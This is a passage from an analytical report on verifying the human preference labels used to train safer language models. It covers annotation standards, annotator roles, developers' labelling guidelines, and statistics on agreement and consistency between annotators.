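These tests are product evidence about the model, which GB/T 45674-2025 does not require, but they are only loosely connected to the labels. GB/T 45654-2025 gives training on safety labels as one example of how to make a model safer, and it expects developers to keep the test results. It does not require them to trace a bad answer back to the labels or to show that the labels made bad answers less common. If a model fails, the developer can't tell from the test alone whether to rewrite the guideline, retrain the annotators or change something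 unrelated to annotation.

### Legal force and use

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In June 2026, SAC (2026) announced plans for 29 mandatory standards. One will cover the security of AI agents, but none will cover annotation.

The basic duties, however, are binding under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that labels data must write clear, specific and workable guidelines, assess the quality of the labels, check a sample for accuracy and train its annotators. During an inspection, it must explain its guidelines to the authorities and supply any data they need, so regulators can already demand to see the guidelines. Penalties include warnings,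 orders to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspension of the service.

GB/T 45674-2025 offers one detailed way to fulfil these duties. GB/T 45654-2025 repeats many of its requirements and supports the registration process for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that has to register such a service has a practical reason to follow both. CSET considers it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

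There is little evidence that developers use the annotation standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it, so some of China's largest developers know it. Two industry guides, CECC's draft *Compliance Guide to Data Annotation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and CSAC's *Security Guide for Providing Generative AI Services to Minors* (2025), cite it as a document that users need in order to apply the guides. These citations show that other standards writers have adopted it, but not that developers follow it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published assessment of a named developer, so it is hard to know how often organisations fail or what they fail on.

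### What a verdict of "conforms" is evidence of

Suppose two developers each have 300 safety comparisons, of which 24 have the wrong label. The first developer's reviewers are careful and find 20 of the errors, which is more than 5% of the batch, so the developer voids it and starts again. The second developer's reviewers hurry and find only six. The developer corrects those six and trains a model on the batch with 18 errors still in it. The second developer's record looks better because it shows fewer errors and no voided batch, and both developers conform to the standard unless an assessor rereads enough of the second batch to notice the remaining errors.

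The 5% limit applies only to the errors that reviewers find, and the standard does not set a minimum share of the actual errors they should find. Careless review therefore makes it easier to stay under the limit. Supervisors' spot checks might reveal the carelessness, but the standard does not give a sample size or target for them. It also does not require anyone to measure agreement between annotators, or set a minimum level for it.

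A verdict of "conforms" is still evidence that the organisation wrote a guideline with the required parts, examined its annotators, had a second person look at every safety item and kept records of corrections. The review requirement goes further than the one in ISO/IEC 5338. An organisation without these controls would have little basis for claiming that its labels were sound.

The value of conformity as evidence of safety also depends on what safety means. Some of the 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism or disclosing personal information, would be on most developers' lists. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. CSET notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The Interim Measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

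The recommended minimum is 200 items for both harming the national image and endangering someone's health, so it does not reflect how severe each harm is.

A user might ask about a case in which officials concealed contaminated food. One answer describes the concealment accurately, and the other avoids the subject. If the guideline treats the first answer as harmful to the national image, an executor who follows it could correctly prefer the second. A reviewer could approve the label, and the records could be complete. The label would pass verification, but nobody would have asked whether the guideline protects the user, because the assessment method does not cover validation. Anyone who relies on a "conforms" verdict therefore also has to read the guideline to find out which harms the labels were meant to prevent.

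## What is a label evidence of, and can a guideline specify it?

A reviewer can learn from a guideline which harms a developer wanted to prevent, but also needs to know whose judgement the labels record. Suppose that, for the question about combining two medicines, an annotator prefers answer A, which is confident but wrong. The annotator may have been mistaken about the medicines, honestly reported a personal taste, or guessed badly at what the developer wanted, and each possibility calls for a different check.

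### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, they judge as the developer would, because the developer has no time to judge every item. In *evidence*, they supply information the developer lacks, either about a fact or a community's views. In *authority*, they have some right to decide how the model should behave because they represent the wider population.

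The table follows Coyne's analysis of how to choose annotators, check their labels and combine them, and adds what would make a label wrong.

| What the annotator supplies | A label is wrong if | Who is qualified | Useful check | How to combine disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's judgement | The developer would have chosen differently | People who predict the developer's choices well | Items that the developer has already answered | Majority vote, which the developer may overrule |
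| Evidence about a fact | It conflicts with the fact | People with the relevant knowledge | A reference work, or agreement between people who judged separately | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports the annotator's view or misjudges the community's | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Comparison of the sample with the population | Keep the shares, such as 60% and 40% |
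| A decision made with authority | The annotator broke the procedure or answered a different question | A random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept | An audit of the selection and the counting | A rule chosen for its fairness |

Suppose the developer's staff wrongly believe that the two medicines are safe together. Under extension, an annotator who shares their belief and prefers A has given the right label, and a pharmacist who prefers B has given a wrong one. If the staff use the question as a *gold item*, an item with an answer fixed in advance to test annotators, the pharmacist will fail it. Extension is therefore a poor basis for medical labels unless the developer's main aim is to get the facts right. In that case, Coyne thinks the extension and evidence roles can coexist, and the developer should choose annotators for their medical knowledge.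 It should also correct the gold item when a pharmacist shows it is wrong.

On factual questions, adding annotators helps only if they are right more often than wrong. If three annotators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If A's confident tone misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, and adding annotators will lower that further. This reasoning comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Coyne counts medication doses as a factual question because developers know no more about them than annotators do. But many annotators don't know much about doses either, so the developer has to find people who do.

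Whether B's warnings sound patronising is a question about users. If 60% of a representative group find them patronising and 40% don't, the 40% are not mistaken, and a majority vote would hide their view.

Authority suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as how hard a chatbot should try to discourage an adult from taking a known risk. In Coyne's view, a lone annotator has no such authority. The annotators must be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to accept their decisions, which developers seldom do explicitly. To the objection that annotators who answer to the developer can't have independent authority over it, Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself. The comparison holds only if the developer stays out of the decisions. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with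 its staff is practising extension, even if it describes the annotators as representatives of the public. Coyne warns that this description can make the developer seem less responsible than it is. In a safety case, the description would also misstate where the evidence came from.

A single choice between A and B mixes questions of accuracy, tone and caution, which may need different annotators, so Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support, since annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Somebody still has to decide how much each quality should count. With the *Safe RLHF* method, the developer can adjust that balance during training, so the decision is made in one place instead of across thousands of separate choices, and a reviewer can question it.

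### One reading or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. A developer uses a *prescriptive* guideline to set out one view that annotators should apply whatever their own opinions, and a *descriptive* guideline to find out what those opinions are. Röttger and colleagues regard neither as better in general, but they warn that if the developer doesn't choose between them, the labels will be neither a survey of annotators' beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

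They tested the difference with 60 annotators, who judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. One group of 20 answered according to their personal feelings. Another 20 received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The remaining 20 answered the same question as the second group but received only a short definition. Average agreement was about 94% with the detailed guidelines, 74% with personal feelings and 73% with the short definition.

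The definition seems to have made almost no difference, and annotators who were given only the definition probably relied on their own views. A developer who defines "helpful" in a sentence or two may get the same result. The experiment was small and concerned hate speech, so the effect could be larger or smaller for comparisons of chatbot answers.

A prescriptive guideline takes a lot of work to write. Röttger and colleagues mention a set of Facebook's content rules, leaked in 2021, that ran to 300 pages, and they note that even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. The benefit is that outsiders can read the view the developer chose and argue with it. Descriptive labelling is a kind of survey, so it needs many people for every item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that used 641 annotators for 15 items. If only one person labels each of 10,000 comparisons,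 the developer learns very little about how views on any one comparison vary.

Extension needs a prescriptive guideline, while a developer who wants a community's views or a representative decision generally needs a descriptive one. Factual questions fit neither kind neatly, because the answer should depend on neither the annotators' feelings nor the developer's own view. But the developer can prescribe the method. If pharmacists are labeling combinations of medicines, for example, the developer can name the reference work they must consult and specify what to do if that work has no entry.

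### What three developers told their annotators

For Anthropic's early data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

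The written guidance was more specific than this suggests. Annotators on the helpfulness task could open a page of worked examples, including one about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reviewer could check a label against the guidance on that page, which was that annotators should never reward an invented price and that admitting to having no current information is a good answer.

On the same page, Bai and colleagues told annotators to fact-check plausible claims and to distrust web links, because the model often made them up. Yet the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that annotators often preferred answers with links that did not work. Those labels went against the written guidance, and most of them presumably stayed in the data, since the researchers did not filter annotators by label quality. A clear rule is of limited use for verification if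 the developer doesn't enforce it.

Some of the guidance reached only part of the workforce. About 30 regular annotators belonged to a Slack channel where researchers discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, the researchers posted new suggestions there, including one to ask the model for important information and treat factual errors as harmful. An annotator who had read this had a reason to mark the confident answer about the medicines as more harmful. Another group, who mostly did the harmfulness task, was not in the channel and might have judged by rudeness or malice instead. Two people could therefore follow their instructions correctly and choose differently. A reviewer checking their labels would need to know which group each person belonged to and when they made the choice.

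DeepMind took a narrower approach in 2022 with its research chatbot Sparrow. Coyne reports that annotators judged whether an answer broke particular rules, such as those against threatening statements and financial advice. Coyne classes these judgements as evidence, but they also involve extension, since somebody at the company had to choose the rules. A reviewer who disagrees with a label can name the rule in dispute, but such rules do not rank two answers that both comply.

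OpenAI set different priorities for training labels and evaluation labels. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce demonstrations and rankings for the InstructGPT model. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers "really care about".

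Suppose a user asks how to get a painkiller without the prescription it requires. One answer explains how, and the other refuses. An annotator should presumably prefer the explanation under the training priority and the refusal under the evaluation priority. Both labels would pass verification against the instructions in force. However, the training label would satisfy a requirement that differed from the developer's own aim, which is a failure of validation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difference and wrote that a different training priority would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

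The researchers also stopped asking annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because judging this took too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. These are easier to check, but each covers only part of what "harmful" means. Another question was whether an answer gave harmful advice, which would cover answer A if the annotator knew that the combination was dangerous.

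### What developers publish about intended behaviour

Developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System-level instructions from OpenAI come next, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then those from users, and finally default guidelines. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

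A ranking like this could settle some disputes between annotators. If a pharmacy has set up its app not to discuss doses, refusing may be the right response to a dosing question the model would otherwise answer. A reviewer can confirm this only if the labelling record includes the pharmacy's instruction as well as the user's question.

OpenAI lists incorrect medication doses among the errors it wants to reduce, so an annotator would probably choose answer B for the medicines item. The document is harder to apply to two accurate answers that differ in tone. Tone generally falls under the default guidelines, which a user can override implicitly, so the annotator has to infer from the conversation what the user would have wanted.

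OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a standard close to verification, in which a reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules, even if some judgement remains at the margins. To help with this, most examples in the document pair a compliant answer with a non-compliant one, often near an important boundary. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier version on the forum LessWrong, objects that the examples are often too easy because there are more than enough reasons for the right answer. Annotators most need examples in which good reasons conflict.

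The Model Spec is not a labelling guideline, however. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people and without every detail of training or internal policy. The 2026 post explains how staff write, revise and test the document but does not mention annotators. The clearest public link to labelling is from 2024, when the first version came out. According to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI intended researchers and annotators to use that version as guidelines for RLHF data, and had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. OpenAI does not seem to have published its labelling guidelines or any record linking clauses of the Model Spec to particular labels.

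Outsiders can still compare the documents with the finished models. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against the behaviour documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and models as judges. It found significant and consistent discrepancies between what developers had promised and how their models behaved. Guo and Wolfe (2026) have since released OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Neither uses the labels, so a reviewer who finds a discrepancy can't trace it to a guideline clause or a batch of comparisons.

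### How much annotators decide for themselves

Even a long list of principles leaves annotators with choices to make. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude *discretion* and propose a way to measure it. They take a list of principles and ask, for each principle separately, which of two answers follows it better. There are three possible outcomes, which the medicines item can illustrate:

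- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. If the principles are to be accurate and to refer people to experts, and B recommends asking a pharmacist, both favour B.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers. A principle of reducing anxiety might favour the confident answer A.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer. A list that covered only racism and conspiracy theories would have this result.

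Annotators have no legitimate discretion when there is consensus, according to Buyl and colleagues, so they call a choice against it arbitrary. Their measure of arbitrariness is:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices on pairs with a consensus

The researchers applied this to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 from a project that had collected them for chatbots. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply each principle to each pair.

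The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. The PKU annotators also judged safety and helpfulness separately. Their safety labels contradicted the consensus of the principles in 14.0% of cases, and their helpfulness labels in 20.0%.

The researchers also examined which principles prevailed when two conflicted. In Anthropic's data, annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as one might expect in data about harmlessness. No principle prevailed every time, so a developer who had meant one to be absolute could have learned from this analysis that annotators did not treat it that way.

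The 28.9% figure is better evidence that annotators' reasons cannot be read from their labels than that the annotators were careless. It is not an error rate, because the annotators never saw the 21 principles and so could not have broken them. One principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, and an annotator may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have applied a principle badly. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, which they attribute to GPT-4o having supplied the consensus itself.

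The method might be more useful before labelling begins. A developer could apply its own guideline, clause by clause, to a few hundred pairs to find where the clauses conflict or don't cover a case. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles may reduce indifference but is likely to create new conflicts, so a developer who wants to reduce discretion also has to say which clause takes priority.

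A good defence of annotator discretion is that developers employ people to exercise it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. If a guideline settled every comparison, a developer might not need human judgement. Buyl and colleagues accept that some discretion is necessary and compare annotators to judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles.

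Judges usually give reasons, and a higher court can review them, whereas an annotator may leave only a click. How much this matters depends on the annotator's role. If the developer wants to know what users find patronising, the annotators' own reactions are the data, and a reviewer should not correct them. If annotators are judging on the developer's behalf, their discretion comes from a gap in the instructions, which the developer may tolerate because filling it would take too much work. For the medicines item, discretion should not decide which answer is accurate.

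### Guidelines that a reviewer can check labels against

A reviewer can verify a preference label against a guideline if the guideline determines the answer, or at least rules out one of the possible answers. To do this, the guideline needs clauses that apply to the item and an order of priority if those clauses conflict. A rule about medical errors is enough only if the guideline also explains how to establish that something is an error.

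Most guidelines mix firm rules with judgement, so asking which labels a reviewer can verify makes more sense than passing or failing the whole document. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, a reviewer could check the labels on invented flight prices but not most choices between two honest answers. With Sparrow's rules, a reviewer could more easily check whether an answer gave financial advice than whether it was threatening. The InstructGPT labels need separate checks for training and evaluation.

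For the remaining items, the reviewer can verify that the developer followed a suitable procedure. If the guideline calls for the annotator's own view, the reviewer can check who the annotators were, what question they answered and whether the developer kept their disagreements. This process evidence supports a claim such as "60% of this group preferred B", but not the claim that B is safer.

To tell the two kinds of label apart, the developer has to record why the annotator made each choice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report, with each label, the guideline clauses they relied on. The usual approaches lose this link between clauses and items, although an earlier project on antisemitism required annotators to name the guideline that applied. A developer of preference data could do the same and add an option for "no clause decides this". The annotator would then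 cite the clause on medical errors for the medicines item, and mark a choice between two equally accurate answers as a matter of judgement.

Citing a guideline clause for each choice takes time, and annotators may choose first and look for a clause afterwards. A reviewer can still check whether the cited clause supports the choice. If annotators keep marking similar items as undecided, the developer also learns where the guideline needs another rule.

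### What a new version requires

A label that was right under version 3 of a guideline may be wrong under version 4. China's annotation standard requires annotators to repeat their training and examination after a significant change, but their existing labels need checking too.

The Model Spec shows how quickly a developer's intentions can change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, lists another in October 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that training may lag behind such changes, but it has not said which of them, if any, led to new labelling guidelines.

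If a labelling guideline did follow the Model Spec, the amount of work after a revision would depend on the kind of change. The table shows which labels a developer would have to examine after each of three example revisions by OpenAI.

| Change | Example | Labels to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | The clause on medical errors gains an example | A sample of the items that cite the clause, to confirm that their labels stay the same |
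| New clause | Principles for users under 18 (December 2025) | Every item to which the clause would have applied |
| New priority | Root rules placed above system instructions, which had been their equals (September 2025) | Items on which two such instructions conflict |
| Deleted clause | Most detailed guidance on style (October 2026) | Items on which that guidance decided the choice |
| New role for annotators | Annotators apply company policy instead of giving their own views | All items, because the old labels answer a different question |

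New clauses are the hardest to trace because no existing label was based on them. Suppose the developer adds a rule that a medical error outweighs style and length. It can't search the 10,000 comparisons for labels based on this rule, but it can search for medical questions if the records include the topic. Perhaps 600 comparisons are medical, 90 of them contain one answer with an error, and annotators preferred the faulty answer in 25 of those 90. The developer would have to examine all 600 to find the 25 labels that need to change. It could leave the other 9,400 alone if the topic records are reliable. Without those records, it would have to examine all 10,000.

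The developer also has to know where each comparison came from. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time and turned every ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs. If a new rule moves the top answer to the bottom, eight of the pairs reverse. A developer who stored only the pairs might correct one and leave the other seven, which contradict the new rule.

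Correcting the labels does not change a model already trained on them. The developer has to fit a new reward model or repeat direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then test the result. The developer should also update any gold items that the new rule affects, or annotators who apply the rule correctly will fail them. It should keep the old guideline and labels for as long as anyone uses a model trained on them, because a reviewer investigating that model's answers will need the version its annotators followed.

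## What does agreement between annotators show?

When no reference work can settle whether a label is right, a developer can ask a second annotator to judge the same item and see whether the two choices match. Agreement is easy to measure and report as a single number, but that number depends heavily on how the developer counts matches and which labels they removed beforehand.

### Three ways to count

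*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. If two people judge the same 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and make the same choice in 730, raw agreement is 73%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for such matches:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond kappa* calculates pe for two labels by multiplying the shares of items to which the two annotators gave the first label, doing the same for the second label, and adding the products. If each annotator chose the left-hand answer half the time, pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

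*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of annotators and for data with gaps, which suits a crowdsourced batch in which few people share many items:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and De is what that average would be after shuffling the labels among all the items. In the example, Do is 0.27 and De is about 0.5, so alpha is also 0.46. If annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, the developer can count large differences more heavily than small ones. Weighted kappa does the same.

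Kappa falls when one label is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners answered "breeding yes" or "breeding no" for 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those were "yes", so kappa was 0.18. If they had agreed on 27 "yes" and 26 "no" answers, the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that the problem affects all kappa-like measures.

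Statisticians call this a paradox. For safety labels, the low value can be more informative. The examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes for which at least one of them said "no". If "no" meant "this answer gives dangerous advice", a reviewer would want to know that the annotators hardly ever flagged the same answers. Because the 88% hides this and the kappa of 0.18 hides how often they agreed on the rest, a reviewer should ask for the four counts behind both figures.

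The way a developer codes the labels can also cause skew. Suppose annotators compare a new model with an old one, shown in random order, and each prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the developer codes each choice as "left" or "right", 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. If the developer codes the same choices as "new" or "old", pe rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.16.

### What the published figures compare

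Developers' published agreement figures for preference data come from quite different comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI measured agreement among the annotators who produced its training data, and separately among a group who had produced none of it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with the annotators'. *TaP* (2025) had people compare answers in the usual way, while *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas and allowed them to declare a tie.

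Other datasets record the strength of a preference or a score for each answer, so their developers report weighted kappa. *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives figures before and after quality checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for labels that had passed a filter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in two datasets, including labels that an earlier filter had removed.

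| Data | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Annotators who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Annotators who produced no training data | 77.3% |
| Anthropic (2022) | Annotators with researchers, on about 320 items | About 63% |
| *HelpSteer2* (2024) | Scores for helpfulness, before and after quality checks | Weighted kappa 0.465, then 0.706 |
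| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Preferences worked out from all the individual scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | All individual preferences, four per item | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| *TaP* (2025) | Annotators with one another, on 300 items | Nearly 80% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | The three most similar labels per item, without the most divided items | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
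| *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) | Annotators with one another, ties allowed | 44% |

The percentages and kappas are on different scales. With two equally common labels, 63% agreement corresponds to an unweighted kappa of 0.26, and 80% to 0.60. People choosing at random among three equally common options would match only a third of the time, so the 44% is less alarming than it looks.

The two InstructGPT figures are a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of how well a developer chose its annotators. OpenAI screened the first group with a test but not the second, and annotators in the second group agreed with each other more often.

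Anthropic's 63% instead measures how closely the annotators' judgements matched the developer's. This is the right comparison if the annotators' job is to extend the developer's judgement. The researchers called the agreement poor, but they suspected that the 320 items were unrepresentative because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. Near-ties are probably not the main explanation for the low agreement, because the dataset excluded every comparison in which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference.

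The highest figure in the table is partly due to how Wang and colleagues selected the labels. They collected three to five labels per item on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and kept the three that were closest together. If those three still differed by more than two points, they dropped the item, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important.

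Suppose five annotators give an item −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, so the item enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second response, with good agreement, although two of the five people preferred the first. With only two options and five annotators, at least three choices must match, so the same rule would report perfect agreement even if everyone had tossed a coin. The six-point scale reduces this effect, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the agreement. They describe the filter openly, but a reviewer can't tell from 0.890 how much the filter, recruitment and quality control each contributed.

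Weighting can also understate disagreements that matter for training. On this scale, a slight preference for one response and a slight preference for the other count as a small disagreement, no worse than the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". But the two slight preferences would give opposite labels to a reward model fitted only to the direction of each choice.

### Two explanations for 73%

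Suppose that every item has a better answer and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 0.73 gives a p of about 0.84. In a batch of 10,000 comparisons with one label each, about 1,600 labels would be wrong. The majority of three annotators would be right 93% of the time, and the majority of five 97%.

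Now suppose that annotators always agree on 46% of the items and in effect toss a coin on the other 54%. They match on all of the first group and half of the second, so their agreement rate is also 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. In this batch, 4,600 labels record a unanimous judgement, and the other 5,400 carry almost no information. Adding annotators would not make those 5,400 more informative, because the majority of several coin tosses is still random.

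Raw agreement cannot separate these cases because it is an average over all items. If q is the probability that an annotator would choose answer A on an item, the expected agreement on that item is q² + (1 − q)². Many different mixtures of easy and divided items have a mean of 0.73. Kappa and alpha cannot separate the cases either, since both are 0.46 in each case if the developer randomises the order of the answers.

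A third label per item does not help distinguish the two cases either. Three annotators would be unanimous on 59.5% of items in both, because with two options the rate of three-way agreement follows from the rate of two-way agreement. With four labels per item, the cases begin to differ, with two-two splits expected on 11% of items in the first and 20% in the second. The difference is easy to see with ten labels per item.

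| Split among ten annotators | Everyone is right 84% of the time | 46% unanimous, 54% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 17% | 46% |
| 9–1 | 33% | 1% |
| 8–2 | 29% | 5% |
| 7–3 | 15% | 13% |
| 6–4 | 5% | 22% |
| 5–5 | 1% | 13% |

A developer could tell which column the batch resembles by collecting ten labels on each of 200 randomly sampled comparisons, rather than on all 10,000. Real data will probably lie somewhere between the two columns.

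Ten annotators can split 5–5 on an item because all of them are undecided, or because half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to ask the same people again. Undecided annotators will repeat their choice about half the time, and those with firm preferences will nearly always repeat theirs.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their own choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, and the researchers then used only the strong ones to test their reward model.

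The participants had written the questions and were reporting their own preferences, so a knowledge gap between annotator and user can't explain the changes. Some of the 32% may have moved to "about the same" instead of reversing. The sample is also too small to establish the size of the gap between strong and slight preferences. Still, if people often change their minds within three days, that probably accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between annotators.

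Few datasets allow an outsider to run either check. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers typically have a prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. To analyse splits and repeats, a reviewer also needs every individual label, with its date and a code for the annotator.

### Annotators can agree and be wrong

*Reliability* means that repeated measurement gives the same result. *Measurement validity* means that the measurement captures what the developer wants to measure. High agreement is evidence only of reliability. For example, the formula above also gives 73% when p is 0.16, so annotators who pick the worse answer about five times in six agree with each other as often as annotators who pick the better answer at that rate.

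Suppose ten annotators without medical training compare the two answers about combining medicines, and all prefer answer A, which is confident and wrong. Agreement is 100%. If the developer replaces one of them with a pharmacist who chooses B, agreement between pairs of annotators falls to 80%, even though the item now has one correct label. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the pharmacist had made the data worse.

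*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators' preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to correct it. Measuring agreement does not correct this error, because annotators who share a bias agree more often.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a similar mistake by the reward model trained on Anthropic's labels. Given a question about how US presidential elections work, the model strongly preferred a polished answer with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538), to one that admitted not knowing. Researchers had written both answers by hand, and they suspect that the model failed partly because it had trained only on answers written by models. The example therefore doesn't prove that annotators would have made the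 same choice, but if they all had, they would have agreed with one another despite being wrong.

### Labels without a stable preference

A preference label can also fail because the annotator has no settled preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should examine this before deciding how to combine labels. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice gave almost unrelated answers.

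Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. An annotator with a genuine preference should give much the same response when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded with the same meaning, and when the two answers swap places. Their judgements on different items that involve the same value should also be consistent with each other. The researchers applied the repetition and wording tests to two existing datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100 or 1 to 100, so the results are only indirect evidence about choices between two answers.

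Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, in which one person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases involved content, such as greetings, on which nobody would plausibly have a preference. Another 14 involved answers that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, these numbers do not show how common either problem is.

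The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have seen real differences between them. Their average ratings for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7.

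Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all the annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half would then change about 11% of the verdicts.

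The more consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

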